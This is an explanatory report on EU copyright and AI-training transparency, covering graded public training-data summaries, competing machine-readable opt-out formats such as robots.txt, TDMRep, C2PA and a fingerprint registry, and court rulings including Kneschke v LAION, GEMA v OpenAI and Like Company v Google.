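Large developers were slow to publish the required summaries. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that both companies had published only very brief descriptions of their training data, and that Mistral had done much the same.

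*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as a public summary. The paper graded all five using 242 criteria, each scored as met, partly met or not met and weighted by importance. Each document received an overall score for transparency, based on whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and another for usefulness, based on whether people could find and understand it.

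Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. One answer given for Phi-4 to a question about the data used was that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so its summary is not due until 2027.

The grades are an imperfect measure of legal compliance because the researchers treated optional fields as compulsory, so a summary could lose marks without breaking any rule. One person scored each document and a second checked the scores, which is less reliable than having two people score it independently. A high grade also doesn't always mean a company revealed much. Bria AI got an A for usefulness partly because it trained its image model only on licensed data, and the template calls for very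 little information about such data.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, reported average grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which releases they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. Some used phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether the company did anything. Mistral did not name its crawlers, which makes it hard for site owners to block them in robots.txt.

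A year after the duty began, no provider had named the domains it crawled, although the template requires large companies to provide long lists of them.

The AI Accountability Lab has found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them, according to the latest count in its *GPAI Training Transparency*. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one. That list is preliminary. For example, it includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which might not need its own summary if it is a version of GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

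| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

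The best grades went to small developers, several of which publish their training data or use only data they have rights to. Their results show that a small team can manage the work of filling in the template, so the largest companies can't easily claim that they lack the resources. But these developers had less to hide, so their results don't prove that a company with valuable secrets could be equally open. Signing the Code seems to make little difference to the summaries, since Meta, which didn't sign, got the same grade as Anthropic, which did.

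### The AI Office's first steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models.

Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that over 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had written to developers that had not published a summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. A company that ignores such a request receives a second one, and can then be fined for failing to reply.

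This approach puts pressure first on companies that have published nothing. It is less clear what will happen to companies with a vague summary. The European Commission told Parliament in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* that the AI Office would check summaries against the template. A missing list of domains should be easy to spot in such a check.

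The AI Office will probably have plenty of time to pursue these cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules from October that would set a five-year limit for imposing a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that limit, up to ten years in total. Under those rules, a provider that left the domains out of its summary in 2026 could still face a fine in the mid-2030s.

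## 2024 to 2026: the search for a common machine-readable opt-out

The Code of Practice commits its signatories to obey robots.txt and any other machine-readable opt-out "generally agreed" through an EU process. When the Code came out in July 2025, there was no agreement on any others, and as of December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published a list. Meanwhile, rightsholders choose among about a dozen formats, most of which hardly anyone uses.

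The formats differ mainly in whether they put the refusal on the website, inside the file or in a central register. A photographer, for example, may want to keep every copy of a picture out of training corpora, including the one on her own website, the one a magazine published under licence and those that readers reposted on social networks.

### How crawlers read robots.txt

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not fetch, and an asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name. The photographer's file might look like this:

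```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /portfolio/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

| Crawler | Group it follows | What it may fetch |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot, from OpenAI | GPTBot | Nothing |
| CCBot, from Common Crawl | CCBot | Everything outside /portfolio/, including /drafts/ |
| A crawler that a start-up launched yesterday | * | Everything outside /drafts/, including /portfolio/ |

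She probably didn't intend the last two results. CCBot may fetch her drafts because a crawler follows the group that names it and ignores the asterisk group. The start-up's crawler may fetch her portfolio because she had never heard of that crawler and so didn't list it. She could block all crawlers by default and allow search engines by name, but any search engine she forgot to list could not index her site.

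A robots.txt file controls which pages a crawler may fetch, but not how those pages are used afterward. If a company uses the same crawler to collect pages for search and for training, a site owner has to accept both uses or refuse both, unless the company offers a separate name for training that the owner can block. Blocking CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, keeps the site's pages from academic users of Common Crawl as well as from AI companies.

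Only the operator of a site controls its robots.txt, so when a photographer's picture appears on a magazine's site or a social network, the operators of those sites decide what happens to their copies. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, an essay opposing opt-out schemes, concludes that they work only for domains the rightsholder controls. Those domains hold most of a newspaper's articles, but much less of the work of photographers and songwriters, who earn their living by having it appear elsewhere.

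A crawler checks robots.txt when it visits a site, so a block that a photographer adds today does not affect copies that crawlers made last year.

### Other notices on the website

Open Future (2024) calls robots.txt and similar notices location-based, because one policy covers everything at a domain or address. The best-known alternative to robots.txt is the TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, which French publishers developed through a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. A site uses it to declare whether it reserves the right to text and data mining, and can link to a page with its licence terms. The declaration doesn't name individual crawlers, so the site doesn't have to update it when new ones appear.

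TDMRep was largely finished before generative AI became a political issue. Its declaration is a crude yes or no, so a site can't use it alone to admit medical researchers and refuse chatbot developers. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, objects that the declaration can also contradict a more detailed robots.txt file and that the linked pages add another point of failure. It puts reported use of TDMRep below 3%.

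Artists on the image-sharing site DeviantArt can also use the "noai" tag, which the site introduced in 2022. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey page by the news industry's technical standards body, describes the tag as informal and never standardised. More recent proposals try to distinguish between uses of content. Content Signals, from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, has separate preferences for search and AI training. Really Simple Licensing extends Cloudflare's vocabulary and, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, adds an overarching category of "automated processing" that works much like text and data mining in EU law.

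A site may use several of these notices at once, but IPTC finds that the overlap between them is inconsistent. The absence of one notice is therefore weak evidence of what the owner wants, and a careful corpus builder has to check for all of them.

### Notices inside the file

The photographer can also write her refusal into the image file, so that it stays with the picture on the magazine's website. The IPTC photo metadata standard, which picture agencies already use for captions and credits, has a field for this called Data Mining.

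A newer format from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) puts a statement on training and mining in a C2PA manifest, a signed record of a file's origin and editing history. The statement can grant permission as well as refuse it, so a program has to read it rather than just detect it. Programs can use the signature to detect tampering with the statement, but anyone can still delete the whole manifest.

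Websites often discard metadata when they resize and re-save pictures, and a screenshot never contains it. Bitkom calls this "metadata decay" and names publishers among those who strip metadata. It also describes adoption of the C2PA mining statements as practically non-existent, at fewer than 50 signed images. The C2PA manifest was designed to show provenance, so it can't prove that the person who signed it owns the copyright.

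In *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), its answer to a Commission questionnaire, Open Future considers C2PA's file-level notices useful for media files that move through controlled systems but poorly suited to web pages that change. Plain text extracted from a page has nowhere to keep such a notice. File-level notices also raise a legal difficulty, because a program normally has to download a file to read its metadata, so a developer has already made a copy by the time it finds the refusal.

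### The Commission's attempt to agree on a list

In 2025 the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) published a study of generative AI and copyright that identified seven opt-out solutions besides robots.txt. The Commission then asked rightsholders and developers whether these solutions worked and who used them. Open Future's answers show that most of the solutions were far from ready.

| Solution | Where the refusal is | Open Future's assessment, January 2026 |
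|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | Website | Clear basis in Article 4(3), little detail; used mainly by news publishers close to its development |
| C2PA statements | Inside the file | Mature and detailed, but vulnerable to stripping; limited adoption |
| ai.txt | Website | Apparently no longer maintained |
| Do Not Train registry, by the start-up Spawning | Central register | Several million entries early on, no longer publicly accessible |
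| TDM·AI, by Liccium | Central register of fingerprints | Strong concept, not in use |
| JPEG Trust | Inside the file | No experience |
| Open Rights Data Exchange, by Valunode | Central register | No experience |

Under the Code, a protocol that no standards organisation has adopted must be state of the art, technically workable, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed at EU level. Wide adoption is hard to achieve because rightsholders have little reason to use a signal that crawlers ignore, and developers have little reason to read one that few rightsholders use. An official list could break this deadlock, but only if the Commission included protocols that aren't yet widely used.

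The consultation opened on 1 December 2025. The original deadline was 9 January (SCL, *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, 2025), but the Commission later extended it to 23 January (CADE, *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*). Two online workshops were to follow, one on the Commission's draft assessment and one to reach agreement. The Commission would then publish the list and review it at least every two years.

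In *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, its summary of the consultation, the picture industry association CEPIC reports strong disagreement among rightsholders. The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). Participants of all kinds disagreed there too, and the Commission delayed the second workshop, according to de Champris's September post *Copyright & AI* (2026) on the blog of CCIA, a trade body for technology companies.

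Picture agencies want the list to contain several protocols. CEPIC told the AI Office that photo metadata, which is not among the seven, should count alongside robots.txt, TDMRep and C2PA. It says the IPTC metadata standard has carried rights information with pictures for more than 20 years and is used throughout news photography and image licensing. This position is sensible for photographers, because robots.txt protects a picture on the photographer's own site, metadata may protect the copy a magazine publishes, and neither can replace the other. CEPIC also fears that waiting for a perfect new standard would delay protection.

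CCIA opposes this. De Champris argues that none of the seven solutions is fit for purpose, and that making developers support several unstandardised protocols would fragment the web and raise costs. He says the Commission has given particular attention to TDMRep and CAWG, both of which he considers unworkable. He objects that metadata is easy to alter, is routinely stripped and does not reliably indicate ownership. He thinks the Commission should leave the work to international standards bodies.

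CCIA's argument about stripped metadata shows that a picture without metadata may still have an owner who refused, but it does not justify ignoring a refusal that is still in the file. IPTC reports that its own survey program reads the Data Mining field in every image it fetches. The objections about ownership and cost are more serious. Somebody who reposts the photographer's picture could add a notice that permits training, and a developer who reads five protocols needs a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

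CCIA also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops while inviting those of rightsholders. The questionnaire's list of eligible participants supports this claim. But the Commission invited every signatory of the Code by default, so Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could represent themselves. The exclusion was more likely to hurt small developers without a policy department.

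There is no sign of a later agreement. On 19 October 2026, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for another Commission consultation, still listed "no agreed standard" as a problem and called for one, along with an EU registry of opt-outs.

Even a finished list would not be exhaustive, because rightsholders could still opt out by any other means that the Copyright Directive allows.

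### A registry of fingerprints

The Commission has also looked for a way to apply opt-outs to copies that rightsholders no longer control. It put a feasibility study for a central registry out to tender in February 2025 and awarded the contract in April, according to the EU Publications Office's *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025). The results came out in July 2026. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study found an EU-wide registry technically feasible and proposed a pilot before any wider rollout.

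The registry would rely on fingerprints, which are codes that software computes from the content of a file. The study favours the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard since 2024. An ordinary checksum changes completely if a single byte changes. One layer of the ISCC instead stays similar when the content does, and other layers cover descriptive metadata, meaning and the exact file. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, an enthusiastic blog post about the study, explains the procedure, which would work like this for the picture of the bridge:

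1. The photographer computes the picture's ISCC, creates a record in the registry and marks it as opted out.
2. A developer downloads a copy from a social network, under a different file name and without metadata.
3. The developer's software computes the copy's ISCC and looks it up in the registry.
4. The registry returns the photographer's refusal, and the developer leaves the picture out of the corpus.

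The photographer doesn't need to know where the copies are, and compression, slight cropping or a change of format shouldn't prevent a match. She can also opt out after her work has been crawled. If developers checked their stored corpora again before each training run, they would find refusals registered since the crawl. A new robots.txt file doesn't affect copies already collected. The registry would not remove anything from an already trained model.

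*The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* lists works that automatic recognition would miss, such as the lyrics in a song, the dialogue in a film, a bootleg recording of a concert or a screenshot of a text. Looser matching would catch more altered copies but also produce more false matches, for instance between two photographers' pictures of the same bridge from the same spot.

The procedure has the same legal problem as metadata, because the developer copies the picture before finding out about the refusal. The study therefore also describes a list of opted-out websites that a crawler could check before fetching anything. The list solves the problem only when the owner has opted out the entire site, and it has the same weakness as robots.txt.

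Under the study's proposal, the registry would not decide who owns a work. It also would not store works or run a licensing market, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' article *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. The study considers procedures for disputes, which the registry would need because a stranger could register a photographer's picture before she did.

STM, the scientific publishers' association, objects in its notice *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would leave open whether AI companies would comply. That is a fair criticism of any opt-out format, but it matters more for a registry because developers would also have to pay to check billions of files. In the United Kingdom, where the government had considered a similar "do not train" register,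 Pinsent Masons reports that creators said opting out would be a heavy burden for individuals and impossible at scale across many platforms and copies. The UK has since shelved its plan for a copyright exception with an opt-out.

The European Commission has told Parliament that the registry must not circumvent the Berne Convention, which forbids making copyright depend on formalities. This is presumably partly why the study presents the registry as an optional supplement, since a registry that became the only effective opt-out would look much more like compulsory registration.

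The pilot would begin with a central search tool connected to the industry and national bodies that already handle registrations. OPI's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from the Greek copyright office, says that the Commission will consider its next steps in light of the study and the EUIPO's work. If the Commission goes ahead, it will have to make the system last longer than Spawning's Do Not Train registry. Rightsholders submitted millions of entries to that registry, but developers can no longer look them up.

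### The IETF's work on AI preferences

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is behind the current robots.txt standard, is trying to let websites state which uses of their content they accept. It set up a working group called AI Preferences about two years ago. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice partly prompted this. The Code also gives the group's results some force in Europe, because signatories have promised to follow later versions of robots.txt that the IETF shows to be workable.

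The group has adopted two drafts. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines a vocabulary of uses, and the other draft specifies how to express preferences about those uses in robots.txt. The vocabulary draft reached its eighth numbered revision in September and expires in March 2027 unless renewed. Keller also works for Open Future and filled in its answers to the Commission, so the two processes share at least one participant.

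Most of the delay comes from the definitions. According to Cooper, the group has largely settled what "AI training" means and, after heated discussion, has provisionally agreed on most of the definition of "search". It still disagrees about what happens after training, such as when a chatbot fetches a web page to answer a question.

### The training-preference signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, four of the largest AI companies decided not to wait. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would honour a new signal in robots.txt, which Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted to the IETF. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, describes the syntax. A photographer who wants to refuse training on everything except her press pictures could write:

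```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The entry uses a name that no crawler has, but it follows the format of an ordinary robots.txt group, so much of crawlers' existing software can read it. The working group's own draft would require more changes. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that the signal governs how companies use content, not whether bots can collect it. A participating company's crawler may still fetch the portfolio, for example for a search engine, but the company should not train on it. The photographer no longer has to know the names of these companies' crawlers, which removes one of the worst defects of the old file.

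| Company | When it will honour the signal |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Already introducing it in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" |
| Microsoft | By 2027 |
| Google | In 2027 |
| Meta | No commitment |

OpenAI will keep its existing crawler controls in force alongside the signal, according to its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. A site that already blocks GPTBot therefore doesn't need to change anything for OpenAI.

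The signal has no official status. Cooper explains that Kelley's proposal is an individual draft, one of more than 1,000 submitted to the IETF each year, and that the working group may adopt it, merge it into its own draft or drop it. Whatever the IETF decides, the signal could become the usual way to refuse training if enough websites use it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, told the trade publication Digiday that backing a draft before the IETF had reviewed it was "the antithesis" of the standards process. Springer is right, but that process had run for almost two years without producing anything publishers could use.

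Springer also objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. For training in the EU, this is a complaint about Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, which has the same default.

More importantly, the companies did not promise to avoid pages scraped by others. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with online publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the companies could still buy pages from third-party scrapers or take them from Common Crawl. The Code of Practice has the same gap for datasets scraped by others.

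OpenAI's wording, "foundational generative AI training", is also narrower than European law, which lets rightsholders reserve any text and data mining. A publisher that relied on the new signal alone might leave other kinds of mining open, such as training a program to sort news stories by topic. A refusal in robots.txt, however, is addressed to everyone who reads the file. Even a company that never endorsed the signal would be unwise to assume it could ignore such a refusal in Europe, although the courts will decide which notices count as machine-readable.

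The signal does not cover retrieval or search either. Cooper finds this notable because Google and Microsoft together have almost the whole search market and could have given publishers a simple way to allow search but refuse training. Microsoft has separately introduced controls that do part of this. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, reports that publishers can refuse training, grounding (the company's term for basing AI answers on retrieved pages) or both, and remain eligible for Bing's search results. However, Microsoft warns that refusing grounding could make a publisher less visible in AI products.

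### Google's AI search and the cost of refusing

Google's version of that choice matters far more to publishers because so many of their readers come from its search engine. Google places AI-written answers above the ordinary links, so readers may not need to click through to a publisher's site.

In June 2026 Google introduced a way for publishers to leave its AI search features without affecting their ordinary search rankings. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the UK ordered Google to offer such an option the same day. In July the European Commission, acting as competition authority, sent publishers a questionnaire to find out whether they planned to use the opt-out, what would persuade them to, and what they thought of Google's decision in May to merge its two AI search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Answers were due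 by 28 August.

A publisher that opts out of Google's AI answers cannot reasonably expect visitors from them. Its links further down the page keep their rank, but that rank is worth less when the AI answer takes up the top of the page. If one newspaper opts out, Google can often write a similar answer from competitors' reports of the same event, so the newspaper loses visibility and its readers still have no need to click. Opting out makes sense mainly for publishers with exclusive material, or if many opt out together.

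Copyright opt-outs don't address this imbalance, since the Code of Practice only encourages search companies not to penalise sites for opting out. Competition rules may be more useful. The European Commission told Parliament that, under the Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms must not rank their own services, including AI, above similar services from others. But that rule protects rival services, and a newspaper whose article is used in an AI answer may not count as one.

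The questionnaire is about search features, not training, but the two are hard to separate for a small publisher deciding what to put in robots.txt. If the publisher believes it will lose readers by refusing AI companies, it may leave its pages open to all their crawlers. A corpus builder who finds no opt-out there can't tell whether the publisher doesn't mind training or is afraid of losing its place in search.

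## 2024 to 2026: what the courts have said about copying for training

Judges decide which notices count as opt-outs, and whether a developer needed permission to copy at all. By December 2026, courts in Hamburg, Amsterdam and Munich had each ruled on a different stage of turning web pages into a chatbot. The Court of Justice of the EU has not yet ruled in its first case on generative AI, but Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion in that case on 3 November 2026.

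### Kneschke v LAION: one photograph in a dataset of billions

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sold pictures through a stock agency. The agency's website showed one of them as a free, watermarked preview. In 2021 the Hamburg non-profit LAION downloaded the preview while building LAION-5B, a table of 5.85 billion picture addresses and captions. LAION's software checked that the picture matched its caption, then added the address and caption to the table. The agency's terms of use, in ordinary English, forbade using bots on the site for any purpose, including downloading and scraping.

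Kneschke sued over that one download. The case was not about training, because LAION only published the table, which other organisations later used to train models.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim against LAION on 27 September 2024. It first rejected LAION's argument that the download was a temporary copy of the kind the 2001 directive allows. LAION had programmed the deletion itself, so the copy was not transient in the sense of the Infopaq ruling. Nor was it incidental, since LAION had fetched the picture specifically to analyse it.

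The judges held that the research exception applied. Kneschke had argued that collecting links produces no knowledge, much as Rosati does. The judges answered that research includes preparatory work, as long as it aims to produce knowledge later. They took LAION's free release of the dataset as a sign that its purpose was not commercial, and held that companies' use of the dataset did not change this. Kneschke had pointed to LAION's links with AI companies, but had not shown that a company controlled LAION and got preferential access to its results. Rightsholders can't opt out of the research exception, so the agency's terms could not help him.

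Although its ruling did not depend on the point, the court said that matching a picture with its caption is a search for correlations, and so counts as text and data mining under the general exception as well. It did not decide whether an opt-out written in ordinary language is machine-readable, but was inclined to accept one if software could understand it. The AI Act requires developers to use state-of-the-art technologies to find opt-outs, and the judges thought it inconsistent to let developers build ever better language software under the exception and then excuse them from using it to read an opt-out.

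Kneschke appealed, and on 10 December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against him again. It held that LAION could rely on both exceptions. The general exception applied because the agency's opt-out was invalid. The court said an opt-out is machine-readable only if software can detect and interpret it automatically, and Kneschke had not proved that software could do this with ordinary English sentences in 2021. The court gave leave for a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so its interpretation may not be final even in Germany.

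The appeal ruling is more useful to companies because, under it, the general exception covered the download, not only the research exception. The general exception is open to anyone, so on the higher court's reasoning a company could have made the same copy in 2021.

The two courts disagree less than it seems, because both tie the meaning of "machine-readable" to the software available when the copy was made. The same sentence in a website's terms can therefore have no effect on a copy made in 2021 but be binding on one made in 2026. ChatGPT came out about a year after LAION's download, and any current language model can tell that the agency's terms forbid scraping. Cost is now a weak excuse for not checking. If each of the 40 million hosts in a Common Crawl release had terms 5,000 tokens long, a small model priced at ten US cents per million tokens could read them all once for about $20,000.

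A better objection is that software may not interpret such terms reliably. Taken literally, the agency's ban on all bots also excludes the search engines that presumably bring it customers, so a program would have to guess what the agency meant. The terms are also usually on a different page from the picture, so a crawler would have to find and read them before copying anything. A dataset builder who crawls German sites today still can't safely treat the 2025 ruling as permission to ignore terms of use, because the ruling was about what software could do five years earlier.

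### DPG Media v HowardsHome: a robots.txt file that named the wrong crawlers

An opt-out in a format that every crawler can read may still be invalid if it names only some crawlers. HowardsHome, a Dutch media-monitoring service, scraped news sites to tell its business customers about new articles. DPG Media and other publishers sued, and HowardsHome relied partly on the general exception. The publishers' robots.txt files blocked several AI crawlers by name, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, but not the one that HowardsHome used. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that this was not a valid opt-out against HowardsHome.

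The ruling fits the way robots.txt works, but it is hard on publishers, few of whom can list every crawler. HowardsHome monitored news and did not train a model, so the decision is only indirect authority on AI. Even so, a publisher that wants to reserve its rights against all mining would be wise to address the reservation to everyone.

### GEMA v OpenAI: song lyrics inside a model

The Munich Regional Court I dealt with a later stage in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and "Atemlos", which Helene Fischer made famous. In response to simple prompts, ChatGPT returned the lyrics largely verbatim without searching the web.

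OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also said that the user who types the prompt is responsible for the answer. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled mostly for GEMA and rejected both arguments.

The judges inferred from the answers that the models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that they had retained the passages and could output them again. The texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. A simple calculation supports this inference, because a model writes one token at a time. Suppose it gives the right next token of a 200-token song a probability of 90% at every step. If the software picks tokens according to these probabilities, the chance of getting the whole song right is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. At 99% per token it is about 13%, and at 99.9% about 82%. A model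 that repeatedly outputs a whole song has therefore fitted its weights very closely to that text.

EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". The Munich court considered it enough that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that a prompt could make them visible again. No one can point to where the weights store a song, just as no one can read a song from the bytes of a compressed music file. A defender of OpenAI could answer that a compressed file exists to reproduce one recording, whereas the same weights produce millions of other texts. That difference is real, but it seems to concern what else the model contains rather than whether it contains the song.

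The court then found that the general exception covers copies a developer makes to assemble and prepare a training corpus, because the developer needs them for the analysis, but not lyrics that stay in the finished model. It reasoned that keeping the lyrics is not part of extracting patterns from them and takes away something the lyricist could sell. Whether anyone had opted out therefore made no difference to this part of the claim.

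The court also found that OpenAI infringed copyright when ChatGPT displayed the lyrics. It held the company responsible because OpenAI had chosen the training data and trained the models, while the users had only asked simple questions. The court dismissed GEMA's claim that garbled versions of the lyrics violated the songwriters' personality rights.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, it held that the model was not an "infringing copy" under British law because its weights did not store the pictures. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because GEMA had shown that specific texts came out of the model, while Getty's case on this point did not depend on recovering particular pictures from the weights. But the British judge asked what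 the weights store, while the German judges asked what people can recover from them, and those questions might lead to different answers about a partly memorised text.

The Munich judgment came from a court of first instance, and OpenAI could appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court. If the judgment stands, a developer that builds its corpus lawfully can still end up with an unlawful model. Popular lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, and models tend to memorise text that recurs often in their training data, so removing duplicates from a corpus has legal as well as technical benefits.

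### Like Company v Google: a singer, a lake and some dolphins

The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI came from Hungary. On 21 July 2023 the website balatonkornyeke.hu reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a summary of the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt. None of this was in the article. Gemini also gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, although a pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875.

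Like Company, which owns the site, is funded by advertising and has no paywall. It sued Google Ireland before the Budapest Regional Court for alleged infringements between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. It did not claim copyright in the articles and relied only on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the Copyright Directive, which covers the online use of press publications by internet services.

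According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Like Company argued that Google had systematically copied its content for training. It said the general exception did not apply because the training caused economic harm and was not scientific research. The second reason is weak, because the exception does not require scientific research. Like Company also said that Gemini's answers replaced visits to its site. Google replied that Gemini does not store copies of articles, but turns training data into tokens and generates new text from probabilities, and that any similarity is incidental.

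The Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice on 3 April 2025, the date given in Stephenson Harwood's *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*. Two concern whether training involves reproduction and, if so, whether the general exception covers it. The other two concern whether a chatbot's answer can reproduce an article or make it available to the public.

Many scholars doubted that this was the right case for such large issues. In their *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urged caution on the Court, which was sitting as a Grand Chamber (the enlarged bench that hears its more important cases). The European Commission asked the Court to reject the whole reference.

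Advocate General Szpunar would keep half of it. Quintais, who helped to draft the scholars' comment, explains why in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). Szpunar finds, at points 26 to 35 of the opinion, that the Budapest court described the technology imprecisely and did not explain well why Like Company counts as a press publisher. He still thinks the Court of Justice has enough information to help a court "which is evidently lost in the AI landscape".

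### Why he would leave the training questions unanswered

The Court of Justice does not answer hypothetical questions, and Szpunar considers the two questions on training hypothetical for separate reasons. The Court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises both reasons.

One difficulty is the lack of evidence that Google trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. The dolphin summary doesn't show this, since its details were invented. Any small publisher would have the same problem, because the AI Act's public summaries don't yet show whose pages are in a corpus. GEMA could prove its case only because the models had memorised well-known songs.

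Szpunar's other reason is that the press publishers' right covers only "online uses" of press publications, and he does not consider training a model to be one. If the Court agrees, no press publisher could use this right against training. Publishers would have to rely on copyright in the articles, which the journalists own unless they have transferred it.

Article 4 of the directive lists the press publishers' right among the rights that the general exception limits, and this reference still has a purpose under Szpunar's reading. It would be odd if mining never involved that right, but someone can mine news articles for an online service without training a model, as HowardsHome did.

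### His provisional views on training

Szpunar nevertheless discusses the training questions at length, in case the Court wants to answer them. He warns at point 3 of *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that he will sometimes express "a provisional view only" on the hypothetical matters and may refine it in later cases. His proposed ruling leaves out the training questions.

For the largest models, the first question is whether EU law can protect rightsholders against training that takes place outside the EU. Under the territorial view that Quintais defends, a Hungarian publisher's opt-out has no effect on copies that Google makes in the United States. The press release does not mention this question, and an answer to it would not be binding. The dispute over recital 106 of the AI Act, under which providers should respect EU opt-outs wherever they train, therefore remains open.

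It is easier to determine where retrieval takes place than where training does. A chatbot's answer reaches a reader in Hungary wherever the servers are, and Szpunar accepts that Article 15 can apply to that answer without breaching the principle of territoriality.

Szpunar concludes that using protected works to train a language model involves reproducing them, and he examines the preparatory stages together with the training itself. Google's point about tokens doesn't change this conclusion, because a developer has to copy articles before it can turn them into tokens, even if no articles remain in the finished model.

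He treats the trained model as a separate matter. The Munich ruling shows why, because installing a model in a country could create a copy under that country's law even if the training took place elsewhere. Suppose a developer trains a model in Virginia and it memorises a Hungarian song. If weights that contain the song are a copy of it, anyone who installs the model on a server in Budapest makes a new copy under Hungarian law. Like Company's case is a poor one for settling this because it has no evidence of memorisation. The Court would do better to wait for a case with facts like GEMA's.

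According to the press release, Szpunar concludes that the general exception for text and data mining in Article 4 permits, as a rule, the use of protected works to train a language model. He bases this on the article's wording, context and purpose. If the Court followed him, it would settle whether the lawmakers of 2019 could have meant the exception to cover a technology they did not foresee.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an account by the German trade site KIberblick, describes the conditions on this permission. A developer must have lawful access and may not get around technical barriers or collect training data from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of pirated books and papers). The limit to "obviously" illegal sources matters to developers who crawl millions of sites, because they can avoid a well-known pirate library but could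 hardly meet Rosati's stricter test of lawful access.

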